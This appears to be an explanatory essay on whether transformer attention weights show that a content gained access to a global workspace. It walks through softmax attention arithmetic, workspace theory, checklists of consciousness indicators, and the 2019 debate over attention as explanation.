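# Do attention weights show which contents gained access to later computation?

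## What does an attention weight measure, and what is access to a global workspace?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each position, and revises those vectors layer by layer. It then uses the result to predict the next token. Attention moves information between positions through many small units called attention heads. At each position, a head divides a total of 1 among the positions it can draw on. Each position's share is its attention weight.

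Global workspace theory, from psychology and neuroscience, holds that the mind consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, plus one small shared store. Contents compete to enter the store, and whatever gets in becomes available to the other processes.

Inferring from a position's large attention weight that its contents probably gained access to the workspace conflates several things that are distinct in the arithmetic of attention and that workspace theorists also distinguish. The inference is understandable, since positions compete for weight and contents compete for the workspace.

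### One attention head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the first transformer, for machine translation, in *Attention Is All You Need*, and softmax heads still use the same core arithmetic. For example, a head might be working at the position of "ran" in the text "the spider ran". At every position, the head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query at "ran" with the keys at "the", "spider" and "ran" itself by taking dot products (multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results). A large dot product counts as a good match.

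Suppose the dot products are 16 for "spider", 8 for "ran" and 0 for "the". In the original model, queries and keys have 64 entries, and the head divides each dot product by the square root of that number, which is 8, giving scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the entries of a query and a key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the number of entries. Without the division, longer vectors would therefore give more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores push the next step into a range where the gradients used in training are close to zero.

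That next step is softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

weight of a position = exp(its score) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all positions)

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives "spider" a weight of 0.67, "ran" 0.24 and "the" 0.09. If the scores had not been divided by 8 first, "spider" would have had a weight above 0.999.

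The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same weights, and so do scores of −98, −99 and −100. The weights sum to 1 even when no key matches the query well, so the weight of 0.67 is relative and means that "spider" matched better than the alternatives. Adding a fourth position with a score of 2 lowers the weight on "spider" to 0.40, although nothing about "spider" has changed.

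Positions compete in this sense because of the softmax. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also tests sigmoid weights, which squash each score separately into the range from 0 to 1. It argues that in some tasks, such as answering questions about pictures, the weights on different objects should "not compete with each other". A sigmoid would turn the scores 2, 1 and 0 into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and adding a fourth position would not change these weights.

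So far nothing has moved. The head now multiplies the value vector at each position by that position's weight and adds up the results: 0.67 times the value at "spider", plus 0.24 times the value at "ran", plus 0.09 times the value at "the". It multiplies this sum by one more learned matrix, the output projection, and adds the product to the vector at "ran". Because every step after the softmax is a multiplication or a sum, the head's output splits cleanly into one piece per position:

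what a position adds = its weight × (output matrix × value matrix × the vector at that position)

This piece is the weighted value vector. Its size depends on both the weight and the length of the transformed value vector, so we would need three more numbers to tell which word in the example contributed most.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "residual stream" for the vector that receives the addition. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have written. What a layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it. The paper reports hints that some heads and neurons do this by writing the negative of what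 they read.

In the same paper, Elhage and colleagues make the most important observation for interpreting attention weights, which is that a head performs two completely separable operations. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from. The value and output matrices determine what information it takes from those positions and how it writes that information to its output. If the head's value matrix were set to zero, its weights at "ran" would still be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because the value matrix isn't used to compute them, but the head would add nothing.

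### Many heads, many layers

A real model has many of these heads. The encoder in the original transformer, the half that processes the source sentence, has six layers with eight heads each. For a sentence of 20 tokens, each head computes 400 weights and the whole encoder computes 19,200. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average over everything it draws on, while eight can pick up different kinds of information from different places at once. Each head applies its own softmax, so its weights for each token sum to 1 separately from those of other heads. "Spider" may get a weight of 0.67 in one head and 0.02 in the next, and no later step in the layer compares the two. The heads' outputs are added to the stream, often in directions that barely overlap.

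Models that write text also need a mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Those positions then get zero weight, so "ran" can draw only on itself and what came before it.

A feed-forward layer sits between each attention layer and the next, and transforms each position's vector separately. After a few rounds, the vector at "spider" represents more than the word itself. It may also carry the word's grammatical role, facts about spiders, and material that earlier heads brought in from other words. Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly for this reason. One position can therefore hold many contents, where a content is a single piece of information that the model represents, such as "the animal is a spider". An attention weight applies to the whole position, so we can't use it to distinguish between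 the contents there.

People have nonetheless looked at attention weights to see what a model is doing since the transformer was introduced. In the original paper, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might, as a side benefit, make models easier to interpret, and they printed examples of heads whose weights seemed to follow the structure of sentences.

### The global workspace

The phrase "global workspace" comes from artificial intelligence, where, according to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, it meant a fleeting memory through which a large collection of specialised programs could cooperate on a problem. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars used the idea to explain how a serial and very limited stream of consciousness can come out of a nervous system that is mostly unconscious, parallel and enormous. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal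 Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) summarises his answer, which is that local processors act on perceptual contents all the time, but a content becomes conscious only when it is broadcast widely to other processors across the brain.

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned this into a hypothesis about neurons. They proposed that cells with long-range connections, especially dense in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, link specialised areas that are not otherwise directly connected. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, list five kinds of system that must take part: perception, the control of movement, long-term memory, evaluation, and the attentional circuits that direct interest. In their account, activity in one of these systems enters the workspace only if top-down attention amplifies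 it and it lasts long enough for many other processes to draw on it.

The workspace has limited capacity. Dehaene (2026) told his students at the Collège de France that only one coalition of processors at a time sends its outputs there. Elsewhere he says the conscious representation is the one that "wins the competition for access". *Apophatic science* quotes this line, which shows how close the theory's vocabulary is to that of softmax. The evidence for a bottleneck comes largely from experiments in which people fail to notice stimuli. In the attentional blink, a person who has just registered one brief stimulus fails to see a second one that follows within a few hundred milliseconds, although they would otherwise have seen it.

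In Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, contents enter the workspace abruptly. Mashour and colleagues define ignition as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation" of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while the remaining workspace neurons are silent. They describe a 2018 experiment by van Vugt and colleagues in which monkeys reported faint visual stimuli by moving their eyes, while electrodes recorded from two visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys reported the same stimulus on some trials and missed it on others. It activated the visual areas either way, sometimes strongly, so a strong early signal was not sufficient for a report. The prefrontal cortex showed strong, sustained activity only when the monkey reported the stimulus. The prefrontal cortex also ignited when monkeys reported a stimulus that wasn't there, so a strong early signal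 was not necessary either.

Ignition is less certain to be a general signature. Researchers have used a brain wave called the P3b to track it, but the P3b can be missing when people report seeing a stimulus that was irrelevant to their task. Mashour and colleagues treat the dispute over what this means as open. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts Dehaene's all-or-nothing entry with Daniel Dennett's rival idea of "fame in the brain", which has no sharp threshold. On Dennett's account, a content can be more or less famous, available to some processes but not others. Both accounts treat access as availability to many processes, but they disagree about whether it comes in degrees.

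### Access and experience

The word "conscious" is ambiguous. In 1995 Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a mental state, from access consciousness. He defined a state as access conscious when it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for the direct rational control of action, including what one reports. This definition describes what a system can do with a piece of information and leaves open whether the system feels anything.

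Researchers have long disputed whether access and experience actually occur separately. Block thinks people can have experiences that they are unable to report. Dennett and some workspace theorists hold that access is all there is to explain. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes views that match or come close to both positions. Dehaene and Naccache expect the separate problem of experience to dissolve, while Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long remain very uncertain about experience in language models even if access is present. The study they discuss, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), looks for access in the J-space, a set of internal directions linked to words, and takes no position on experience.

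Butlin and his co-authors also reduce the workspace theory to four conditions that one could check in a machine. The machine must have specialised modules that work in parallel. It must also have a workspace of limited capacity, with a selective attention mechanism that determines what enters. The workspace must send its information to all the modules, and its current contents must influence what enters next.

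### From a large weight to access

Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, devote a passage to keeping attention and access separate in humans. They complain that William James's famous definition of attention, the mind's taking possession of one object out of several, mixes up two processes. Selection picks out what is relevant and amplifies it. Access is the taking possession. Experimenters have drawn people's attention to the location of a target that stayed invisible to them, and attention can amplify the processing of a stimulus that never becomes conscious. In a cluttered scene selection does seem to be a precondition of access, and Dehaene and Changeux describe attention as a frequent "gateway". With a single object on a plain display, people can apparently become conscious of it without selecting it first. (Mashour and colleagues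 add a fair caution about some of these experiments: people attended to a place and missed a feature at that place, so attention and awareness had different objects.)

For a transformer the route from a large weight to access has four steps.

- **Selection:** a head gives a position a large weight.
- **Delivery:** the head passes a particular content from that position on to the receiving position.
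- **Use:** later computation depends on that content, so that the output would differ without it.
- **Broad availability:** many different later processes can draw on the content.

In "the spider ran", the weight of 0.67 on "spider" establishes selection, for one head, between two positions. The weight would be the same whether the head copied "the animal is a spider" or only "this noun is singular", and a head that handles grammar would need only the second. Even if the information that the animal is a spider reaches "ran", later layers may ignore or overwrite it. If one later circuit does use it, for example to make "web" more likely further on, that circuit may be the only one that can.

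The last gap is familiar in psychology, where the brain can use information in a narrow way that falls well short of what Block meant by access. Dehaene and Naccache describe experiments in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five, just after another number had flashed up too briefly, and too well masked, for them to see it. People answered faster the closer the hidden number was to the visible one, and brain measurements showed that the hidden number had covertly activated the motor cortex before they made their main response. The brain had clearly used the hidden number, but people could not report it, and in similar experiments they could not build a deliberate strategy on hidden information. Dehaene and Changeux cite a related finding that an unseen number can enter into one arithmetical operation but not into a series of two arbitrary ones.

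The steps also don't all require a large weight in the head being examined. A content can reach "ran" through another head, or through a small weight on a long value vector. A content that is already in the stream at "ran" needs no attention to stay there.

Two standard tests of influence are ablation and gradients. Ablation removes a component or a content, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures how the output changes. A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if an internal number changed very slightly. Both give evidence about whether the model uses a content, which an attention weight alone cannot establish. Showing that a content is broadly available takes more evidence, because the same content has to affect tasks that have little in common, such as counting the spider's legs, naming it in French, and deciding whether to leave the room.

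## Who treats attention as competition for a workspace, and what does that assume?

Most researchers who connect attention with a global workspace want to build a workspace and use attention to select what enters it. They design the system so that a content that wins the competition for attention is placed in a store that many modules can read. Inferring from an ordinary language model's attention weights that the heavily weighted positions gained access to something is a different step. Hardly anyone takes it explicitly, although a few writers come close.

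### Attention as the entrance

An early proposal came from the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017). He describes a learning agent with two internal states. One is a very large vector, which he compares to the content of almost the whole brain at a given moment. The other, the "conscious state", is a very small vector that an attention mechanism extracts from the large one:

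conscious state = C(large state, previous conscious state, random noise)

Here C is a learned network. The noise makes its choice partly random, so the agent can explore different interpretations and plans. Bengio uses "conscious" to mean accessible for verbal report, reasoning and control of behaviour, which is close to Block's access consciousness.

In Bengio's proposal, attention selects elements of the state, ideally single facts such as whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table. It selects contents directly, whereas a transformer's attention weight applies to everything stored at a position. A separate mechanism turns the selected elements into predictions or actions. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how to train the selection mechanism. If the agent were rewarded only for accurate predictions, its attention would select things that are trivial to predict but useless.

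VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, credit Bengio with linking his idea to the workspace theory, although he does not name the theory in his 2017 text. They propose connecting separate networks, such as those for vision, language and movement, through a shared space that translates between them. The workspace produces a query that reflects the current task, and each module produces a key. When a module's key matches the query, the system connects that module and copies its current activity into the workspace, which then translates the copy into the format of every other module. Very strong or surprising inputs have a "master key" that fits any query.

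VanRullen and Kanai's design copies every winner into the workspace. This broadcast makes the information "available" to the other modules, but doesn't guarantee that any of them will use it. For example, when the visual module recognises a tiger, the word "tiger" and a plan to run away both arise in the workspace automatically, but the system runs only if its movement module is connected at that moment. They also warn that "attention" means different things in machine learning and in neuroscience.

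Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) implemented the idea in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. In their version of a transformer, each position is treated as a specialist, and the workspace is a handful of memory slots. The slots supply the queries, and the specialists supply the keys and values. A softmax over the specialists sets how much each one writes into each slot. A stricter variant, top-k, lets only the k highest-scoring specialists write. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the "spider" example and k = 2, "the" would write nothing, whereas the ordinary softmax would give it a weight of 0.09.

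After the writing step, every specialist reads from the slots, also through attention, with its own query and its own softmax over the slots. A content can therefore enter the workspace and still get very little weight from a particular specialist.

Goyal and colleagues propose the workspace as a replacement for ordinary self-attention, in which positions communicate in pairs. For 100 positions, one ordinary head computes 10,000 weights, while a workspace with eight slots needs 800 for writing and 800 for reading. Their paper builds "competition for access" into a transformer, but it treats the ordinary transformer as lacking a shared workspace. For models that write text, their design can keep a separate version of the workspace for every position, in which case no single store would serve the whole text.

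In *Associative Transformer*, Sun, Ochiai and colleagues (2023) built a bottleneck with a hard limit on the number of tokens it admits into an image network, where each token is a small patch of a picture. On one standard set of pictures, the bottleneck admits 512 tokens from a pool of about 32,800, or 1.6%. The pool contains patches from every picture in the training batch, so a patch of one picture competes with patches of hundreds of others. The selected patches slowly update a memory of general expectations about patches, which the model freezes for evaluation. The bottleneck is real, but a patch that gets through it mostly shapes what the model learns about patches in general, rather than becoming available for the task at hand.

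### Reading a workspace into existing networks

In *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022) used four criteria for a workspace to judge the Perceiver, a network that other researchers had designed without the workspace theory in mind. The Perceiver uses attention to read its input into a separate set of vectors, process those vectors, and read out the results. Under the four criteria, a workspace should handle a changing set of modules, attend to them selectively, maintain information over time, and manipulate that information.

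Juliani and colleagues argue that the Perceiver meets the criterion of selective attention because its attention can favour or ignore a module depending on what the module contains. This claim is about what the mechanism can do, and they don't infer from any particular weight that a content entered the workspace. They then tested the model's behaviour, with mixed results when they added distractors.

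Their four criteria do not include a capacity limit. Sun and colleagues do include one in their list of workspace properties, and their comparison of architectures marks the Perceiver as lacking it. Ryota Kanai co-wrote both papers, so the requirements for a workspace vary even between papers that share an author. Whether a network qualifies can therefore depend on which list the assessor uses.

Sun and colleagues also come close to treating the weights themselves as evidence of competition. They reason that if tokens compete in ordinary attention, training should concentrate the weights on a few of them. To check, they trained a 12-layer image transformer and counted how many of the 65 tokens each head needed to reach a combined weight of 0.90. (In the "spider" head, two of the three positions would be enough.) The most selective heads were common in layers 3 to 6, and the great majority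 of those needed half of the tokens or fewer. Heads in the first layer and the last two spread their weight over most of the image. These counts are decent evidence about how selective each head is, but they don't show what the selected tokens pass on, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that they do.

*Is GPT-4 conscious?* (2024) goes further, describing attention heads as selecting parts of a prompt for further processing and calling this conceptually similar to the way conscious organisms focus on objects. It also says that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 96 attention heads and could therefore attend to 96 parts of a prompt at once. That doesn't follow, since one head spreads its weight over many positions and several heads may favour the same one. If it did follow, it would weaken the workspace reading, because a system that can attend to 96 things at once, with none pushing out the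 others, doesn't look like one with a limited-capacity store.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents a more careful version of this idea. Attention heads compress information into parts of the residual stream, and all later layers can read those parts within the same forward pass (one run through the layers, which yields a prediction of the next token). This is a kind of broad availability, but it comes from the design of the stream and extends to whatever any head writes there. Later layers can read even material from a position with a weight of 0.02, so content doesn't need a large weight to be readable.

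### What the checklists ask for

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) turned several theories of consciousness into lists of properties to look for in AI systems. Bengio, VanRullen and Kanai are among the 19 authors. These lists are the source of the four workspace conditions that Butlin and his co-authors restated in 2026: parallel modules, a limited workspace, broadcast, and contents that influence what enters next.

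Two of the conditions involve attention. In one, attention selects what gets through the bottleneck into the workspace. In the other, it depends on what the workspace already holds, which lets the system consult one module after another in a complex task. An attention head that does not feed a small store fails the limited-capacity condition, however concentrated its weights are. Butlin and colleagues treat the conditions as indicators, which should raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious without settling the matter. Their later article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, takes the same approach.

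The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini set a similar requirement in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024). Representations must compete to enter the workspace through an information bottleneck, and both the modules' activity and the workspace's own state must influence which ones get in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this requirement to language agents, programs that surround a language model with a memory, goals and plans. In the agent they propose, a separate competition function outside the attention heads picks a limited set of representations for the workspace.

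In *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), Tait and colleagues applied six workspace markers to attention heads. Two of the markers bear directly on attention. The selection marker requires that losing candidates have no comparable influence during that cycle. The capacity marker requires a principled limit on how many items can enter the workspace, with the rest excluded.

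Tait and colleagues rated basic transformers, without tools or added memory, as "partial" on selection and "weak" on capacity. Attention influences what enters the next update of the residual stream, but the influence is soft and spread over many heads, and no separate coordinator suppresses the contents that receive less attention. Some of the models they rated also contain a router that chooses which subnetworks to run for each token. They count this as a choice of computation, which does not decide which content becomes available. They could not inspect the internals of most of the models, so they reasoned from the general transformer design, and they attached low confidence to every "partial" rating.

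### Is there anything to compete for?

The objection behind these low ratings is that ordinary transformers have no bottleneck. Self-attention computes the relevance of all tokens to one another in parallel. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) argue in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that nothing in it makes representations "vie for access to a limited-capacity resource" or forces the system to choose. Sun and colleagues, who set out to build a workspace, also mark the standard image transformer as having no bottleneck in their comparison.

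In the workspace theory, content that loses the competition stays out of the store, and most other processes can't use it. In attention, a position with a weight of 0.09 has lost in only one head. It may win in another, and its vector remains available to every later layer. Softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1, but this doesn't create a store that can fill up. If ten heads give the most weight to ten different positions, all ten contributions are added to the stream.

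The bottleneck matters to the inference from attention weights to access because it would tie winning the competition to broad availability. In Goyal and colleagues' design, the winning content is written to the one place every specialist reads from, so a large weight in the writing step nearly amounts to access. Without that shared place, a large weight describes what one head is doing at one receiving position, while other heads and positions may be doing something else.

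One reply is that Dennett's "fame in the brain" allows for soft competition, because on that view access comes in degrees. This reply is limited, because fame still means availability to many processes, which a weight in one head doesn't measure. The better reply is that training may produce a bottleneck that nobody designed. Chandaria and colleagues qualify their verdict in light of the J-space findings, but note that people still dispute how well the word "workspace" fits.

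So the objection works against anyone who infers a workspace from softmax alone, but it doesn't settle what a trained model contains. The J-space consists of directions linked to words, and a single position can hold several of them at once. Even if a bottleneck of that sort exists, attention weights on positions might not show what gets through it.

### The inference, premise by premise

None of these writers sets out a full argument that a large attention weight shows access. Such an argument would need four premises, each building on the one before, which makes it weaker than it looks. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

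1. A large weight on a position picks out a particular content there. Suppose a researcher edits the vector at "spider" so that it represents an ant, and the weight stays at 0.67. The match then depended on something else at that position, perhaps on its being a noun, and the weight gives no reason to single out the animal. A position that draws a large weight whatever word stands there would defeat the premise more thoroughly.

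2. The head delivers that content. This fails if the weighted value vector is close to zero, or if it carries something else, such as the fact that the noun is singular. If the head adds the same vector to "ran" for a spider as for an ant, the animal's identity did not travel through this head.

3. Later computation uses the content. The evidence against this would be that a researcher removes the delivered content, or replaces it, and the output stays the same on prompts where it ought to matter. An unchanged output is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the same content may arrive by another path. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) raises this problem for any candidate workspace that shares the residual stream with all other computation, since it "may leave redundant routes open". A convincing negative result would have to block those routes as well.

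4. Many different processes can use the content. Here the damaging result would be a narrow effect. Replacing the spider with an ant might make "web" less likely further on, while the model still answers that the animal has eight legs and still gives the French word for "spider". The researcher has to ask for each of these things separately, because a content can be available to a process that has no occasion to use it, like the plan to flee from the tiger. Tait and colleagues add a useful control: the intervention should leave the production of candidate contents largely intact. Otherwise a broad effect might only mean that the researcher had damaged the model further upstream.

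## What did the dispute over attention as explanation establish?

The third premise, that later computation uses the information from a heavily weighted position, has been tested the longest, though the people who ran the tests were not thinking about a workspace. By the late 2010s it was common to colour the words of a text by their attention weights and present the darkest words as the reason for a classifier's answer. In 2019 several groups tested whether those words were the reason and reached different conclusions.

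Most of the models in this dispute were small recurrent classifiers. A typical one uses a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction, such as the probability that a film review is positive. This is in some ways an easy case for the premise, because there is only one set of weights and only one later layer where the content that attention passes on could be lost. But the BiLSTM has already mixed information across words before attention is applied, so the hidden state at "the" may hold a good deal of information about "spider".

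### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained BiLSTMs on seven binary classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge notes. They also used question answering and natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

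"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's influence on the output. The first was the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the weights held fixed, and the second was leave-one-out, the change in the output when the word is deleted. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between weights and gradients ran from 0.08, on one class of a hockey-versus-baseball task, to 0.47, on one class of the diabetes notes. For leave-one-out, it ran from 0.05 to 0.44.

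Jain and Wallace then replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word on its own. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, so the BiLSTM's mixing of information across words is a likely cause of the weaker correlation. When the vector at "waste" represents only "waste", its weight is a fair guide to the word's importance.

One objection is that agreement between measures is a poor test, because disagreement counts against attention only if the other measure is nearly right. Neely and colleagues made this objection in 2021 and found little correlation among a range of attribution methods, as Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. Jain and Wallace had already conceded that gradients are no ground truth and that irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings. But they also found that gradients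 and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, which is hard to explain by noise alone. The leave-one-out result seems more damaging than the gradient result, because leave-one-out directly measures whether the output depends on a word.

### Would other weights have given the same answer?

The best-known experiments in "Attention is not Explanation" changed the attention weights and held the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the BiLSTM put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the median change in the output was 0.006. They then searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output almost the same. They found a set that emphasized "was" instead of "waste"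 and still gave a probability of 0.01.

To measure how far apart two sets of weights a and b are, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where m is the average of a and b and each sum runs over the words:

divergence = ½ × sum of a ln(a/m) + ½ × sum of b ln(b/m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no word gets weight in both. For a large share of texts, the search for alternative weights came close to this maximum while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification, or 0.05 in question answering. The main exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words seem to determine the prediction in those cases, and moving weight away from them did change it.

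Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this computation and chosen new weights for each text separately, so no actual model had produced the alternatives. An average review in the IMDb film dataset has 179 tokens, which a two-way classifier reduces to a single number. It would be surprising if only one weighting gave that number. They argued that finding another explanation does not make the first one false.

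This part of the dispute conflated whether other weights could have given the same output with whether these weights drove this output. If a toy classifier's final layer receives −4 from "dreadful", −4 from "waste" and 0 from "a", and outputs their weighted sum, then weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give −3.6. Swapping the first two weights also gives −3.6, so other weights could have given the same output, even though "waste" contributed −3.2 of the total under the original weights.

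Conversely, the output can depend heavily on the weights even when the most heavily weighted word contributes nothing. If "a" gets a weight of 0.8 and the other two words get 0.1 each, the total is −0.8, none of which comes from "a". Moving the large weight to "waste" changes the total to −3.6.

Only the second question bears on access. If the model delivered and used a content, that remains true even if something else could have produced the same answer. The adversarial weights are good evidence that the output does not uniquely identify the attention weights, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still presents the lesson this way. They are weak evidence about whether "waste" mattered in the original run.

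### How many weights must go before the decision changes?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) came closer to addressing the second question. They took classifiers trained to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or to predict the star ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. In the "spider" head from earlier, removing the weight on "spider" would leave 0.73 on "ran" and 0.27 on "the".

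They began by removing one weight at a time. Removing the largest weight usually moved the output further than removing a random one, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close in size. This supports attention as an explanation, but the effects were often tiny. In the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, only the top weight's removal changed the decision in about 8% to 12% of documents, and neither removal changed it in 84% to 90%.

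Next, Serrano and Smith ranked items by attention weight and removed them from the top down until the model's decision flipped. If the weights identify what drives the decision, removing a few items should be enough. They compared this ranking with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision score with respect to each weight. The weight ranking often needed fewer removals than the random one. But in every model whose encoder mixed neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the weight ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In 10 of these 16 models, it needed fewer in more than half of the test documents.

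In the recurrent models, the decision also often changed only after a large fraction of the words had been removed, and some of the models attend to hundreds of words at once. The decision changed much sooner with an encoder that mixes only neighbouring words, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

These results could mean that the heavily weighted contents did not drive the decision, or that the same information also reached it from other positions. A document may signal its topic in several sentences, and a recurrent encoder can spread a word's information over many hidden states. Setting the weight at "waste" to zero removes that position's contribution, but neighbouring positions may still carry the information that something was a waste. The results are therefore stronger evidence against inferring a position's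 importance from its weight than evidence that any particular content went unused. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report a broader objection from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention can't be a causal explanation. In their view, a causal explanation requires changing one variable while leaving the others alone, and no one can change attention in a deep network that way. This seems too strong for the models discussed here. Serrano and Smith overwrote the weights after the encoder had finished, so the hidden states did not change. They did break the usual dependence of the weights on the hidden states, so the final layer may have received unnatural inputs. The results therefore need careful interpretation, but we can still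 learn something from the test.

### Does the model need its attention in the first place?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran experiments on the two-way classification tasks, first training BiLSTMs with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If attention matters, these models should do clearly worse than models that learn their attention weights. They compared the models by F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On one set of news articles, equal weights scored 0.960 and learned weights 0.964. On hockey versus baseball, the scores were 0.934 and 0.942. The gap was larger for the diabetes notes, at 0.706 and 0.775. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the first two tasks, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

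This is a fair objection to part of the original evidence. If a model does equally well with flat weights, we learn little about models that rely on attention from finding that shuffling its weights doesn't change its output. But the objection doesn't justify using heat maps on those tasks, because someone looking at one can't tell that the model could have done equally well with flat weights.

They then trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes their starting values, to see how much the seed alone changes attention weights. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the weights hardly changed from seed to seed. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less impressive. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable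 attention on the diabetes notes, and concluded that interpreting a model by its attention weights can mislead. Both papers are probably right here. Variation between seeds makes alternative weights less surprising, and it also means that we can learn little from one model's weights about how the task has to be solved. Neither point establishes what caused a given model's output on a given run.

To meet their own objection about detached weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries as whole models. Each adversary learned to minimise, for every text,

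loss = (difference from the original model's prediction) − λ × (difference from its attention weights)

where λ sets how hard the training pushes the weights apart. These adversaries did exist. On IMDb, one reached an average divergence of 0.62 from the original weights, out of a possible 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905 against the original 0.902. The diabetes notes were harder. A divergence of 0.41 cost nothing, but at 0.65 the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690, below that of equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easier to manipulate than its users would like, though the text-by-text search had exaggerated the effect.

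Their last test handed the learned weights to a simpler network that looks at each word without its neighbours. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help it. The F1 scores were:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
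| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights guided the simpler network better than the weights it learned by itself. The adversary's weights were much worse, except on the anaemia notes, where a few words mark most positive cases. This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights are far from arbitrary and tend to be higher on informative words.

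It is weaker evidence that the BiLSTM used those words, because a list of informative words can help a second network whether or not the first relied on them. The adversary's weights could still have affected its own predictions, even though they performed poorly in the second network. If the adversary's encoder had moved the information in "waste" to the state at "was", a large weight on "was" would help the adversary but not a network that receives only the word "was".

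### Tasks with two texts

Both sides had based their firmest conclusions on classifiers that read a single text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that these were the wrong models to test. In these classifiers, the weights depend only on the text and on learned parameters, so attention works like a gate that scales each hidden state. In natural language inference, question answering and translation, the weights also depend on other text, such as a question or the words translated so far.

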